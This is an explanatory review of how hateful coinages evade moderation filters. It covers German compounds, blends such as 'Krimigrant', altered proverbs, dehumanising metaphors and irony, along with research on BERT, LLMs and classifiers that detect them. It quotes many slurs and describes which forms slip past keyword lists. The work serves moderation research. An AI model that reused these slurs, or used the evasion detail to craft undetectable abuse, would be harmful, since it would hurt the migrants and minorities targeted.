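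Jaki and De Smedt make this point about compounds and adjective-noun pairs. They found about 3,500 such pairs almost exclusively in their hateful tweets, though most occurred only once or twice. Bick agrees that a secure link between target and insult helps detection. He cites a study by Malmasi and Zampieri in which single words were better clues to hate speech than pairs or triples of neighbouring words, arguably because neighbouring words may be unrelated. The study supports his view only indirectly because it used English, which writes most compounds as separate words.

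To use the link, an operator could combine a splitter with two lists, one of group names and one of words that become insulting when attached to them. The filter would flag a compound only if it contained a word from each list. Three hundred entries would then cover all 20,000 words in the earlier example. The second list could also include words that are far too common to flag alone. *Hund* ("dog") is harmless in *Schäferhund* ("German shepherd") but very likely an insult after the name of a religion.

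This rule can even catch some compounds with harmless parts. Bick found a family of words that place Muslims in the Stone Age, including *Steinzeitislam* and *Steinzeitreligion*. Once the operator notices the stereotype and adds *Steinzeit* to the second list, the filter will catch *Steinzeitmoslem* and versions with other names for Muslims. The operator still has to notice each stereotype, but this is much less work than finding each word.

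The rule has two weaknesses. First, a compound doesn't specify how its parts are related. An *Islamistenfreund* is normally a friend of Islamists, not a friend who is one. The second, more serious weakness involves the ending *-feindlich* ("hostile to"). According to Bick, people use it only when they value whatever comes before it, so someone who writes *muslimfeindlich* ("anti-Muslim") is probably objecting to hostility. If *feindlich* is on the second list, the filter will flag the objection.

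Second, many hostile compounds don't name a group. Bick lists *Transfernomaden* ("transfer nomads") and *Versorgungssuchende* ("welfare seekers") as terms for migrants who supposedly come for benefits. Neither contains a word for migrants, Muslims or any nationality, so the first list has nothing to match. Filters also miss fused words such as *Krimigrant*, because these don't contain both source words in full.

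Finding new entries automatically is difficult too. Researchers can search for code words by comparing the contexts in which words occur, but they need enough examples of each word. As Bick remarks, such methods catch an established single-word euphemism more easily than a wide range of rare compounds. Of the combinations found in his table of disease compounds, about three in five occurred fewer than five times in the entire collection.

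## Why are blends harder to recognise than compounds?

A compound splitter is designed for words whose parts are all complete, so it only has to find the boundaries between them. This doesn't hold for blends such as *Krimigrant* (*kriminell* + *Migrant*), in which the source words lose letters or share them.

Linguists disagree about what counts as a blend. According to Renner's 2015 essay *Lexical Blending as Wordplay*, some accept any word in which at least one source word has lost letters, while others use a stricter definition. Blending is also common outside German and English, and Renner cites studies of it in Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Hebrew.

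Blends vary a lot in how much of their source words they retain. The English examples below come from *Will it Unblend?* (Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein, 2020), and the German ones from Bick.

| Blend | Source words | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| *shoptics* | shop + optics | Both words, sharing *op* |
| *Krimigrant* | kriminell + Migrant | *Migrant*, but only *krimi* from *kriminell* |
| *hatriotism* | hate + patriotism | Neither word whole |
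| *Nafri* ("North African") | Nord + Afrikaner | Neither word whole |
| *innoventor* | innovator + inventor | Neither word whole, with their letters interleaved |

Pinter and colleagues collected 142 English blends. In 59% of them, each source word contributes one unbroken run of letters, as in *Krimigrant*. The rest are messier, like *innoventor*. Earlier research found that up to 95% of blends from a curated word list were of the tidier kind. Pinter and colleagues suggest that words that catch on may be simpler in form. If so, the newest blends, which no list contains yet, are also harder to split into their source words.

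### Three ways of searching for Krimigrant

Whole-word lookup misses *Krimigrant*, and substring matching finds only the harmless words *Krimi* ("detective story") and *Migrant*. Flagging every word that contains both strings would catch *Krimigrant*, but also *Migrantenkrimi*, a harmless word for a detective story about migrants.

A compound splitter doesn't help either, because it can't use the same letter twice. After it splits off *krimi*, only *grant* remains. In Bavaria and Austria, *Grant* means a bad mood, so a splitter with a large enough dictionary would divide the word into "detective story" and "bad mood".

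The third method compares runs of three letters, so it can find a partial match:

| Word | Three-letter sequences | Found in *krimigrant* |
|---|---|---|
| *krimigrant* | kri, rim, imi, mig, igr, gra, ran, ant | – |
| *migrant* | mig, igr, gra, ran, ant | 5 of 5 |
| *kriminell* | kri, rim, imi, min, ine, nel, ell | 3 of 7 |
| *krimi* | kri, rim, imi | 3 of 3 |

Every sequence in the blend comes from one of its two source words. But the three it shares with *kriminell* are exactly the three in *Krimi*, so they point to detective stories as strongly as to crime. The program therefore gets a clear signal for the target but a weak one for the insult. A compound such as *Asylschmarotzer* keeps every sequence from both parts and adds only two at the joint.

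*Krimigrant* is fairly easy to recognise, but *Nafri* is harder. Its three-letter sequences are *naf*, *afr* and *fri*. Two of these are among the seven in *Afrikaner*, and none are in *Nord*. Classifiers that use letter sequences as clues would therefore have very few for recognising *Nafri*.

Letting the filter accept near matches can hide the wordplay it needs to detect. Bick records *Sprenggläubiger*, a pun that changes one letter of *Strenggläubiger* ("strict believer") to bring in *sprengen* ("to blow up"). A program that corrects one-letter errors would change this back to *Strenggläubiger* and remove the accusation of terrorism.

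### How BERT handled new blends

Language models that read subword tokens don't need to find a whole word in a list. Pinter and colleagues tested whether this was enough for BERT to connect a new blend with its source words. They used words that a bot had recorded when each first appeared in the *New York Times*, between November 2017 and March 2019. The set included 142 blends, 121 transparent compounds, such as *quizmaker*, and 49 opaque compounds, such as *deathbox* for a dangerous car.

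The test had three steps:

1. Give BERT the newspaper sentence containing the new word. BERT represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the vectors for the word's tokens.
2. Replace the new word with its source words, so that *shoptics* becomes *shop optics*, and average the vectors for those.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

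If BERT links *shoptics* to shops and optics, the similarity should be high. It was high in every layer for both kinds of compound but much lower for blends, especially in the early layers, which mostly capture the form of the text.

Blends were harder to recognise than compounds even when Pinter and colleagues compared words with the same kind of relation between their parts. This held in all six of the categories large enough to test. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be fully explained by the different kinds of meaning people use blends to express, although in 38% of the blends one source word described an attribute of the other, compared with 23% of the compounds.

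They then tested the effect of form by turning the compounds into artificial blends, which they called "smoothies". A program trained on real blends removed letters from each compound at about the rate real blends lose them. For example, *bow* and *person* became *boerson*, and *junk* and *time* became *junime*. The sentences and intended meanings stayed the same.

BERT's similarity scores fell far below those for the original compounds and came close to those for real blends. This is good evidence that the missing letters cause most of the difficulty. There was no human comparison, so the result doesn't show that people would do better on the same words, and *junime* would probably baffle most readers too. People who coin real blends can choose an overlap that readers will recognise.

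Pinter and colleagues found that correcting BERT's tokenisation hardly changed the results. The tokeniser often cuts words in the wrong places, which seemed a likely cause of the difficulty, so they supplied the correct cuts, feeding *shoptics* to the model as *sh*, *op* and *tics*. A correct cut splits a compound into whole words, but it often leaves a blend in fragments like *sh*, which could come from hundreds of words.

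### Splitting a blend and rebuilding its source words

To interpret a blend step by step, a program has to detect that the word is a blend, split it in the right places and then identify the words the pieces came from. Pinter and colleagues left detection for later work but cite an earlier classifier that sorted new words by type and reached an F1 of only 0.31 on blends.

In tests of cutting blends into their parts, the best program, a tokeniser trained on news text, got 24% right, and BERT's tokeniser got 22%. The best result on compounds was 39%. A neural network trained on 1,579 existing blends did worst of the trained systems, with 5%, which suggests that blends don't follow a pattern that a program can easily learn from the order of the letters. The tokenisers often treated part of a blend as a familiar word. One cut *chipster*, from *chicano* and *hipster*, into *chip* and *ster*.

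For the last step, the researchers gave each program the correct cuts and had it rank the pairs of words that could have produced the blend. For *thrupple* (*three* + *couple*), the candidates included *thrash* for the first word and *example* for the second. The researchers' own method replaced the blend with two blanks and used BERT to predict the missing words from the rest of the sentence.

| Method | Correct pair ranked first |
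|---|---|
| BERT, with the sentence | 26.4% |
| BERT, without the sentence | 12.7% |
| Word embeddings | 12.7% |
| Neural network reading letter by letter | 2.1% |
| Similarity of spelling | 1.4% |

Even with the correct cuts, the best method got nearly three quarters of the blends wrong. About half its successes depended on the surrounding sentence, and it tended to do well when a source word appeared nearby, as *eggs* did near *eggcessories*. In 40% of the newspaper texts, at least one source word occurred in a sentence that contained the blend. Context may well help less on social media, because someone who posts *#Krimigrant* to like-minded readers doesn't have a journalist's reason to explain a new word.

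All the methods found the second source word more easily than the first, probably in part because fewer words fitted the second position. In *Krimigrant*, the second word names the target, and the first, which is harder to recover, is the insult.

### Newer models do better

BERT is very small by today's standards, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. More recent tests suggest that large language models can often interpret blends, though these newer tests are easier in some ways.

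For *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?*, Georgiou (2025) invented 30 Greek words: ten blends, ten compounds and ten derivatives, which add a prefix or suffix to an existing word. Thirty native speakers and ChatGPT each chose one of three definitions for every word, without any context. No answer was right or wrong, so Georgiou measured how often ChatGPT agreed with people.

| Type of word | Agreement with the most popular answer | Average agreement with individual speakers |
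|---|---|---|
| Blends | 9 of 10 | 52% |
| Derivatives | 8 of 10 | 53% |
| Compounds | 3 of 10 | 34% |

ChatGPT agreed with the majority on nearly all the blends, which Georgiou had expected to be difficult. On compounds, it agreed about one time in three, which is the rate expected from guessing.

This doesn't mean that compounds are generally harder to recognise. Georgiou suggests that the blends in the study may have been more transparent. One was *texnotomía*, from the Greek words for "technology" and "innovation", and both ChatGPT and the speakers probably recognised the sources. ChatGPT also chose from given definitions, so it never had to recover a source word unaided. The study used ten words of each type, so a few unusual items could change the result, and the speakers agreed with each other only slightly (a kappa of 0.11 for both blends and compounds).

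The parts of a compound are usually easy to see, but the relation between them can be unclear, as with *Islamistenfreund*. In a blend, the parts can be hard to identify. Once a model has identified them, the meaning may be no harder to work out than a compound's. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of Korean neologisms, fits this explanation. When given the definition, which a moderation system usually lacks, five recent models analysed 82% of blends correctly, against 65% of derivatives.

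### Why blends suit contempt

People usually blend words deliberately. Georgiou cites the linguist Ronneberger-Sibold's view that speakers form compounds effortlessly by established rules but have to think about a blend. Greek linguists have argued that people coin blends for effect, for example to be ironic or playful. That effect depends on readers noticing the blend, so a good blend remains recognisable. In *Unpacking contemporary English blends*, Beliaeva describes blends such as *blizzaster* (*blizzard* + *disaster*) as compact and attention-catching, but clear enough for readers to identify their parts.

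The fusion can also make an accusation stronger. *Ein krimineller Migrant* ("a criminal migrant") allows that other migrants aren't criminals. *Krimigrant* has no separate adjective to remove. Bick argues that the blend makes the negative attribute a more inherent part of the target than the two-word phrase does.

Many blends, such as *Brexit* and *Burkini*, are harmless. Beliaeva studied blends of a personal name with another word in *Is Play on Words Fair Play or Dirty Play?* (2022). According to Ruzaitė's summary, these blends are more likely to be derogatory, and they appear in different contexts from the same names left unblended. Giomi finds the argument convincing, though he would have liked more examples, and adds that the potential for aggression is greatest when the person is a politician.

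Beliaeva gives examples of blended names in the abstract of a talk, *What's in a Blended Name?* (2022). *Trumpocalypse* joins a name to a common noun, while *Messidona* joins the names of two footballers, Messi and Maradona. The talk drew on English, Russian and Ukrainian texts. Natalia Knoblock, who edited the book containing Beliaeva's chapter, told Asher in an interview that she had noticed people blending someone's name with an insulting word in comments on the conflict in Ukraine.

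The same thing happens in German and Lithuanian. Bick found *Murksel*, from *Murks* ("botched work") and *Merkel*, and Ruzaitė found many blends of politicians' surnames with taboo words. Most of these express contempt but aren't hate speech under the UN definition, which excludes comments on public officials. So Beliaeva's work helps explain why blends suit insults, but it doesn't show how many hateful posts contain one.

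### From new coinage to list entry

Blends aimed at refugees are closer to the UN definition. Ruzaitė describes a 2016 study by Würschinger and colleagues of three English words that had appeared the year before: *rapefugee*, *rapeugee* and *rapugee*. All three fuse *rape* with *refugee*, and opponents of policies that welcomed asylum seekers used them as propaganda. The researchers used web pages and tweets to track how often and in what ways people used each form over time, but didn't measure how often the words appeared in hate speech.

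Two source words normally make one compound in a given order, but they can make several blends, as the three competing forms show. A filter entry for the substring *rape* would catch the first two forms but miss the third, and it would also flag *grape* and *therapeutic*. The longest string that all three share with *refugee* is *ugee*, and listing that would flag every mention of refugees. Listing each whole blend is safer, but someone has to see the blend first.

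A successful blend can also become a model for others. The Lithuanian *tolerastas*, or "tolerast", combines the word for "tolerant" with *pederastas*, an insult for gay men. The word is also part of Russian hate speech vocabulary, and Ruzaitė cites a 2017 guide by Patin, according to which it implies that minorities tyrannise the majority. Writers apply it to people they consider too tolerant, whatever their sexuality, but it works as an insult only if the reader shares the writer's contempt for gay people.

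Lithuanian commenters have formed other words from it, including the adjective *tolerastiškas* and the abstract noun *tolerastizmas*, and have made similar blends such as *liberastai*, for liberals. Spelling correction would again do harm, because *tolerastiškas* differs by one letter from *tolerantiškas*, the ordinary adjective for "tolerant".

Listing works much better. A substring entry for *tolerast* catches the adjective, the abstract noun and *pedetolerastai*. It misses *liberastai*, which the operator can add separately. A shorter entry, *erast*, would catch all of these words, but it would also flag *nerasti*, the everyday Lithuanian verb for "not to find".

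A familiar blend is often a better list entry than the parts of a compound. *Moslem* and *Steinzeit* have many innocent uses, but almost nobody writes *Krimigrant* except to insult migrants or to discuss the insult. A single substring entry also covers the plural *Krimigranten* and the hashtag. The variant *Krimmigrant*, which Bick also records, contains the whole word *Immigrant* and would need a second entry.

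The filter is therefore weakest when a blend is new. Bick notes that groups often turn these words into hashtags, which should make them easier to spot, because a hashtag must keep the same spelling to connect posts. But many coinages never become hashtags. Alongside established slurs, Ruzaitė found words that occurred only once in the comments she studied. Adding such a word to the filter's list would catch nothing more unless someone used it again.

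## How can an altered proverb or a metaphor attack without an abusive word?

An altered proverb or a metaphor can attack people using only everyday words, without the unfamiliar word that a new compound or blend introduces. An operator who understands the post may therefore still have nothing to add to the lexicon.

### One changed word in eleven

The tweet that Jaki and De Smedt quote, "Warum in die Ferne schweifen, wenn das Fremde liegt so nah?", has eleven words, and ten of them come straight from the familiar saying. The writer has only replaced *Gute* ("good") with *Fremde* ("foreign"). A reader gets from there to an attack on immigrants in three steps:

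1. The reader recalls the saying. *Schweifen* ("to roam") is a rather literary verb, so most German speakers will probably recognise the line before they reach the changed word.
2. The reader notices *Fremde* where *Gute* should be.
3. The reader works out that putting the foreign in the place of the good is a complaint about how many foreigners there are in Germany.

The hostility depends on the word *Gute*, which isn't in the tweet at all.

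Proverbs suit this kind of attack because people know them by heart and tend to treat them as common sense. Jaki and De Smedt cite the proverb scholar Wolfgang Mieder, who describes proverbs as fixed, memorable expressions of wisdom and traditional views. A writer can use a proverb to reduce a complicated issue to a simple image, and changing its wording attracts attention and shows off the writer's wit. The tweet never says that there are too many foreigners, so the writer can easily deny the attack and claim that it was a joke about travel.

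Some writers leave the proverb unchanged. One user in the same collection posted the German saying that a jug goes to the well until it breaks. Jaki and De Smedt interpret this as encouragement to right-wing voters to keep fighting the system, but only someone who knows the context could tell what the jug stands for.

### Comparing a post with stored proverbs

A program can imitate the first two steps if it has a collection of proverbs:

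1. Split the post into words, as a keyword filter does.
2. Retrieve the stored proverbs that share an uncommon word with the post, such as *schweifen*. This saves comparing every post with every proverb.
3. Calculate the edit distance, which is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the proverb into the post.
4. If the distance is small but not zero, report the words that differ.

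For the tweet about the foreign, the distance is 1, and the program reports that *fremde* has replaced *gute*.

German fairy tales traditionally end "und wenn sie nicht gestorben sind, dann leben sie noch heute" ("and if they haven't died, they are still alive today"). In a messier example from Jaki and De Smedt, a tweet about Germany's domestic intelligence agency ends "und wenn sie nicht gestorben sin, beobachten sie noch heute" ("and if they haven't died, they are still watching today"). The distance between the two endings is 3 because the tweet misspells *sind*, omits *dann*, and replaces *leben* ("live") with *beobachten* ("watch"). Only the last change conveys the message. The program could also reach 3 by pairing *beobachten* with *dann* and treating *leben* as the missing word, and it would then report the wrong replacement.

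The collection also has to contain the right version of each saying. The line about roaming is a popular adaptation of Goethe's "Willst du immer weiter schweifen? Sieh, das Gute liegt so nah." Only five of Goethe's eleven words match the tweet, so a program that stored only his original would probably miss the connection.

These problems are fairly easy to fix with more proverbs and some tolerance for typing errors. It is much harder to tell why someone altered a proverb, because people do it all the time, especially in headlines and advertising. In the table below, the first line is the real tweet and the other two are invented.

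| What "lies so near" | Words changed | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *das Fremde* ("the foreign") | 1 of 11 | Attack on immigrants |
| *das Bier* ("the beer") | 1 of 11 | Advertisement for a local brewery |
| *das Finanzamt* ("the tax office") | 1 of 11 | Joke |

The operator could narrow the search by flagging a post only if the new word relates to migration, ethnicity or religion. That would rule out the beer and the tax office. But a museum could use the tweet's exact wording to advertise an exhibition about its city's many cultures, and nobody could tell the two apart from the sentence alone. Jaki and De Smedt's reading of the tweet as hostile is convincing partly because they found it on one of 112 profiles they had chosen for repeatedly posting racial slurs, profanity and violent rhetoric.

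### Fixed expressions as a clue for a classifier

A simpler idea is to mark the words in a post that belong to a fixed expression and let a classifier learn whether this helps detect hate speech. Zampieri, Illina and Fohr (2021) proposed this as a new feature in *Improving Automatic Hate Speech Detection with Multiword Expression Features*. The expressions are groups of words with a conventional meaning, and many are as ordinary as *pick up*.

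A follow-up paper, *Identification of Multiword Expressions in Tweets for Hate Speech Detection* (Zampieri, Ramisch and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of finding such expressions in English tweets. One used a list of 3,255 expressions, and the other used neural networks trained on labelled examples. The list had the same weakness as a lexicon of slurs, since 78% of the expressions in the test tweets weren't on it. It found 21% of all the expressions in those tweets, while the best network found 38%.

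They then added this information to a hate speech classifier and tested it on four sets of English tweets. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category.

| Classifier | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Without information about expressions | 72.0 |
| With expressions found by the list | 73.3 |
| With expressions found by the network | 73.5 |

The gain is small, and some of it may not come from fixed expressions. The improved classifier also received a separate representation of every word in the tweet, which the basic one didn't have. An earlier design, which added word representations only for words inside an expression, averaged 72.4 with the network and 72.9 with the list. The network found nearly twice as many expressions as the list but improved hate speech detection by only 0.2 points more.

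Even a larger gain would be weak evidence about altered proverbs, because the classifier learns only whether each word belongs to an expression, not whether someone has changed the expression or what the original was.

### Can language models spot a changed saying?

Most common proverbs appear many times in a large language model's training data, so the model doesn't need a separate collection of them. No published test seems to check whether such a model can recognise hate speech in an altered proverb or a pun. The closest tests use harmless sayings and cover the reader's first two steps, which are recalling the original and noticing the change.

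In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 100 common Italian proverbs. The models first had to complete each proverb from its opening words. They were then given four invented endings and had to choose the exact one or answer that none matched, which was always correct. For "actions speak louder than words", the invented endings might include "at higher volume compared to speech", which means the same, and "quieter than words", which means the opposite.

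| Model | Completed the proverb correctly | Rejected all the false endings |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 64% |
| Grok 3 | 94% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 6% |

Models that could recall a proverb did not always detect a change to it. Mensa and colleagues also read the step-by-step reasoning of two models, which often included the correct ending but missed that it wasn't among the options.

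But the scores probably understate how well the models would do at moderation. Most models' errors were usually endings that meant the same as the original, a reasonable guess for a model told to complete the proverb, whereas a hateful alteration changes the meaning. Judging by the breakdown of errors, o3 chose the opposite ending in only about 1% of its answers, although Llama 4 Maverick did so in about 20%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

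*FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports a similar test in Persian with 200 fake idioms and proverbs. Some replaced one word in a real saying, so that "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" became "The sun won't stay behind the clouds". Others reversed the meaning of a real saying or were invented from scratch. On average, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes as genuine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 62% and Gemma 3 accepted 83%. The models generally handled single-word replacements better than reversed meanings, which is mildly encouraging because the German tweet replaces a single word.

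The wording of the question strongly affected the results. Hosseini and colleagues asked about each saying twice, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes with one wording and 63% with the other. All 200 sayings in this part of the test were fake, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. This part therefore didn't measure how often the models would mistake a genuine proverb for an altered one.

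Both tests also tell the model to examine a saying, whereas a moderation system would have to notice an altered proverb among other posts and then take the third step, working out what the change implies. *ePiC* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021) tested language models on unaltered proverbs and found that they struggled compared with people at tasks such as matching a proverb to a short story. *WISDOM* (2026), a test covering several languages and regions, found that proprietary models explained traditional proverbs much better than open ones, which often missed the intended meaning. A platform that runs an open model on its own computers, perhaps to save money or protect users' privacy, may therefore get worse results.

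### Stock metaphors and new ones

Metaphors recur, so they are easier to prepare for than altered proverbs. In Jaki and De Smedt's collection, the most inventive metaphors were about politics and politicians. One user suggested that Angela Merkel had escaped through an open window from the laboratory of Erich Honecker, the former East German leader. Comments about refugees tended to use widespread dehumanising metaphors, especially the parasite. An operator is therefore more likely to already know the metaphors aimed at migrants, who need protection more than politicians do.

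Bick sorts the main metaphors about immigration into four groups:

| Group | How it presents immigration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | A contagion that spreads | *Islaminfektion* ("Islam infection") |
| Natural disaster | A destructive force that nobody can control | *Flüchtlingslawine* ("refugee avalanche") |
| War | An invasion that calls for defence | *Migrantenarmee* ("migrant army") |
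| Body | A threat to the nation as a living organism | *Volkskörper* ("body of the nation") |

The groups often overlap. *Invasionsschwemme* ("invasion flood") combines war with disaster, although an invasion is planned and a flood isn't. A small change to a word can also alter the accusation. *Migrantenflut* describes a flood that simply happens, while *Migrantenflutung* suggests that someone is flooding the country on purpose, which fits the conspiracy theory that politicians want to replace the population.

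A keyword list can catch some of these metaphors. *Volkskörper* is a good entry because it recalls Nazi language and has few other uses today, although the filter will also flag historians who write about the term. The rule that flags compounds that join a group name to a damaging word, such as *Infektion*, also catches many disease and war metaphors. It doesn't help much with the body metaphor, which according to Bick is mostly spread over several words.

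Disaster metaphors are harder to list because some have become normal language. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) note that people may say "waves of immigration" without noticing the metaphor. They cite earlier research showing that even authors who support immigration use water metaphors. A filter that listed such phrases would flag a lot of ordinary journalism.

The operator also needs to know which metaphor a post contains, because some are more dangerous than others. Mendelsohn and Budak explain that a metaphor suggests a remedy. If a post describes immigrants as water, the obvious answer is a stronger barrier, such as tighter border controls. If it describes them as vermin or parasites, extermination starts to look plausible.

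A new metaphor can follow the same logic as a stock metaphor without sharing any words with it, for instance by describing a country as a container about to burst. Detecting such metaphors requires a more flexible method than a list.

### Teaching programs to detect metaphors

Lemmens, Markov and Daelemans, in *Improving Hate Speech Type and Target Detection with Hateful Metaphor Features*, tested whether information about metaphors helps classifiers identify the type of hate speech and its target. They annotated all the hateful metaphors in a collection of Dutch Facebook comments and gave this information to several classifiers, including ones based on BERT. The added information improved results on both tasks. This shows that metaphors are a useful clue, but a platform would first need a program that finds them in new posts.

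Mendelsohn and Budak built such a program for English tweets about immigration. It covers seven concepts: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. For each concept, it gives a tweet a score in three steps:

1. A large language model lists the metaphorical words in the tweet and assigns each to a concept. The program divides the number of words for a concept by the natural logarithm of the tweet's length plus one, so that a metaphor counts for more in a short tweet. One water metaphor in a six-word tweet gives 1 / ln(7), or 0.51.
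2. A second, smaller model compares the meaning of the whole tweet with example sentences for the concept, such as "they flood in". This can pick up a metaphor even if no single word gives it away.
3. The program adds the two scores.

When the researchers compared tweets with only the name of a concept, such as "water", the program gave too much weight to literal uses, like tweets about migrants crossing the sea. They therefore wrote the example sentences in step 2, which are 104 short sentences that use the concepts metaphorically and contain little else.

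To test the program, they had volunteers from an online panel label 1,600 tweets, averaging eight people per tweet. They counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of its labellers did. They measured the program's performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a random metaphorical tweet a higher score than a random tweet without a metaphor. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | ROC-AUC |
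|---|---|
| Comparison with example sentences only | 0.625 |
| GPT-4-Turbo's list of words only | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.746 |

Even the combined method puts about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. That error rate may be acceptable for studying trends but is too high for removing posts automatically. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and a current one might do better.

Even a perfect metaphor detector could not reliably identify hate speech, because people also use dehumanising metaphors to express sympathy or criticise others' language. Mendelsohn and Budak applied their method to 400,000 American tweets and found that conservatives used all seven kinds of metaphor more than liberals did. Liberals also used them quite often, so the researchers read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each concept. Some used the metaphor directly, for example by calling migrants a wave. Others expressed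 sympathy, as in "they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals". Others quoted politicians who had called immigrants rats to criticise those politicians, or turned the metaphor against political opponents.

A filter that flagged animal metaphors would therefore remove some posts that object to treating people like animals. The researchers point out that even critical uses may help make a metaphor seem normal. That could be a reason to avoid repeating the metaphor, but it hardly justifies deleting posts that protest cruelty.

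### How praise becomes an insult

Irony can make even the most positive words hostile, as when *Goldstück* ("gold nugget") means an unwelcome immigrant. Bick traces such words to official jargon or politicians' quotes, which users then repeat with contempt.

The new meaning probably develops gradually. At first, readers have to recognise the quotation. A writer repeats the praise next to a report of a crime, for instance, and readers see the contrast. After enough repetition, they no longer need the crime report or the original quotation, because the word has become a name for the group. An outsider who meets it for the first time may take it as a compliment.

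A lexicon of positive and negative words would make the same mistake. Adding *Goldstück* to a list of abusive words would wrongly flag posts that use it for gold coins or as an affectionate name for a child or partner. The rest of the post may show which meaning is intended. If it mentions a stabbing or a deportation, the word is probably meant as an insult.

Fixed code words like this are easier to handle than new irony because an operator can at least learn them. *Fachkräftelawine* ("skilled-labour avalanche") makes sense only to readers who remember the promise that refugees would provide Germany with skilled workers. Jaki and De Smedt found users who wrote *der friedliche Islam* ("peaceful Islam") ironically, but someone defending Muslims could write the same words and mean them.

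Bick describes irony as a "civilized" way of sharing hateful views that like-minded readers will understand but algorithms and legal frameworks will not catch. He concludes that a sarcastic tweet calling a politician an *Araberumarmer* ("Arab-hugger") isn't hate speech as a whole, although right-wing readers might take the word that way. Another ironic tweet calls someone an *Intelligenzallergiker* (a person "allergic to intelligence") and implies that people like them live on benefits. Bick thinks that one probably is explicit hate speech. Other readers could easily disagree with either judgment.

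### People disagree about indirect attacks too

Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, looked for a way to reduce such disagreement. They were preparing to label MaNeCo, a collection of over 2.5 million comments from the *Times of Malta* website, including about 380,000 that the newspaper's moderators had deleted.

In an earlier, smaller collection of Maltese comments, hostility towards minorities was often indirect. One commenter called illegal immigration a cancer that would bring down Europe if nobody eliminated it. Another asked whether Malta would become "the New Caliphate", a question whose hostility is clear only to readers who understand the allusion. Some comments were ambiguous even after close study. Under an article about a Nigerian woman in Malta who wanted to bring one of her children there, a commenter demanded that the authorities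 let her reunite with her daughter "in Nigeria". This could be a clumsy expression of sympathy or a call to deport the woman.

The researchers suspected that the label "hate speech" was itself part of the problem, because people set the threshold in different places. They tested this with 24 people, mostly academics and students, and 15 comments. Half the group simply decided whether each comment was hate speech according to the definition in Maltese criminal law. The other half answered a series of more specific questions:

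1. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, is the target an individual or a group, and which group?
3. How does the writer express it? The options included insults, stereotypes, sarcasm, suggestions and threats.

The researchers then used the second group's answers to label each comment as hate speech or not. They counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat.

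| | Yes or no | Series of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 | 0.69 |

With only 15 comments and different people in each group, the difference could easily be smaller or larger in a bigger test. The conversion rule may also have produced some of the extra agreement by settling difficult cases in advance. The altered proverb about what is foreign contains no suggestion or threat, so it wouldn't count as hate speech under this rule, even if people thought it was very hostile.

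The series of questions also didn't remove the disagreement about indirect language. People agreed fairly well on the attitude and the target, but much less on how the writer expressed the hostility. Some admitted being tempted to call a comment negative just because they disagreed with it.

Volunteers agreed even less in Mendelsohn and Budak's study, where they only had to decide whether a tweet contained a certain kind of metaphor. Their agreement was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The two researchers who tested the instructions beforehand on 80 tweets reached 0.67, so training or expertise probably helps.

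A program's score depends on how many labellers must agree before a tweet counts as metaphorical. The combined method with GPT-4-Turbo had a ROC-AUC of 0.695 when one labeller in ten was enough, and 0.859 when nine in ten had to agree. An operator could get fairly reliable results by acting only on metaphors that nearly everyone recognises, but would then miss many of the subtler ones.

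## What do trained classifiers catch, and what do they miss?

Unlike a keyword filter, a trained classifier can flag a word that isn't on any list. The German classifier that Jaki and De Smedt built in 2018 is simple enough to follow step by step, and systems built much later share some of its weaknesses.

### A German classifier from 2018

Jaki and De Smedt searched Twitter for derogatory keywords and looked through the profiles that had used them. They kept 112 far-right profiles that posted vigorously about refugees and had at least three offensive or illegal tweets. Between August 2017 and April 2018, they collected over 50,000 tweets from them.

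For comparison, they collected 50,000 "safe" tweets. About 20,000 came from elected politicians of all parties, whom they expected to discuss the same issues without being offensive. The other 30,000 each came from a different user and were about things like family, work and holidays.

A tweet therefore counted as hateful because of who wrote it. When Jaki and De Smedt read a random sample of 2,000 tweets from the far-right profiles, they found some harmless ones, including a wish for a nice holiday.

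Their classifier is an averaged perceptron, which works like this:

1. Break each tweet into clues. The main ones are three-letter sequences. The others are letter pairs, single characters such as punctuation marks and emojis, words, and pairs of neighbouring words.
2. Give every clue a weight, starting at zero. To judge a tweet, add up the weights of its clues and predict "hateful" if the total is above zero.
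3. After a wrong prediction, change the weights of that tweet's clues. Raise them if the tweet was hateful and lower them if it was safe.
4. Continue through the training tweets, then average each weight over the whole process, so that the last few tweets don't have too much influence.

Jaki and De Smedt trained the classifier on nine tenths of the tweets and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time, and averaged the results.

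| Clues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter sequences | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| Also letter pairs and single characters | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| Also words | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Also pairs of neighbouring words | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Also usernames | 86.2% | 86.1% |

A classifier using only three-letter sequences did nearly as well as one using all the clues. The final version had an F1 of about 84%. Jaki and De Smedt left usernames out of it because a classifier that relies on them becomes a blacklist of known accounts.

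These clues were far more useful than the general tone of the vocabulary. A program that flagged every tweet with a negative SentiWS score would have a recall of 32% and a precision of about 59%, compared with 50% precision for flagging tweets at random.

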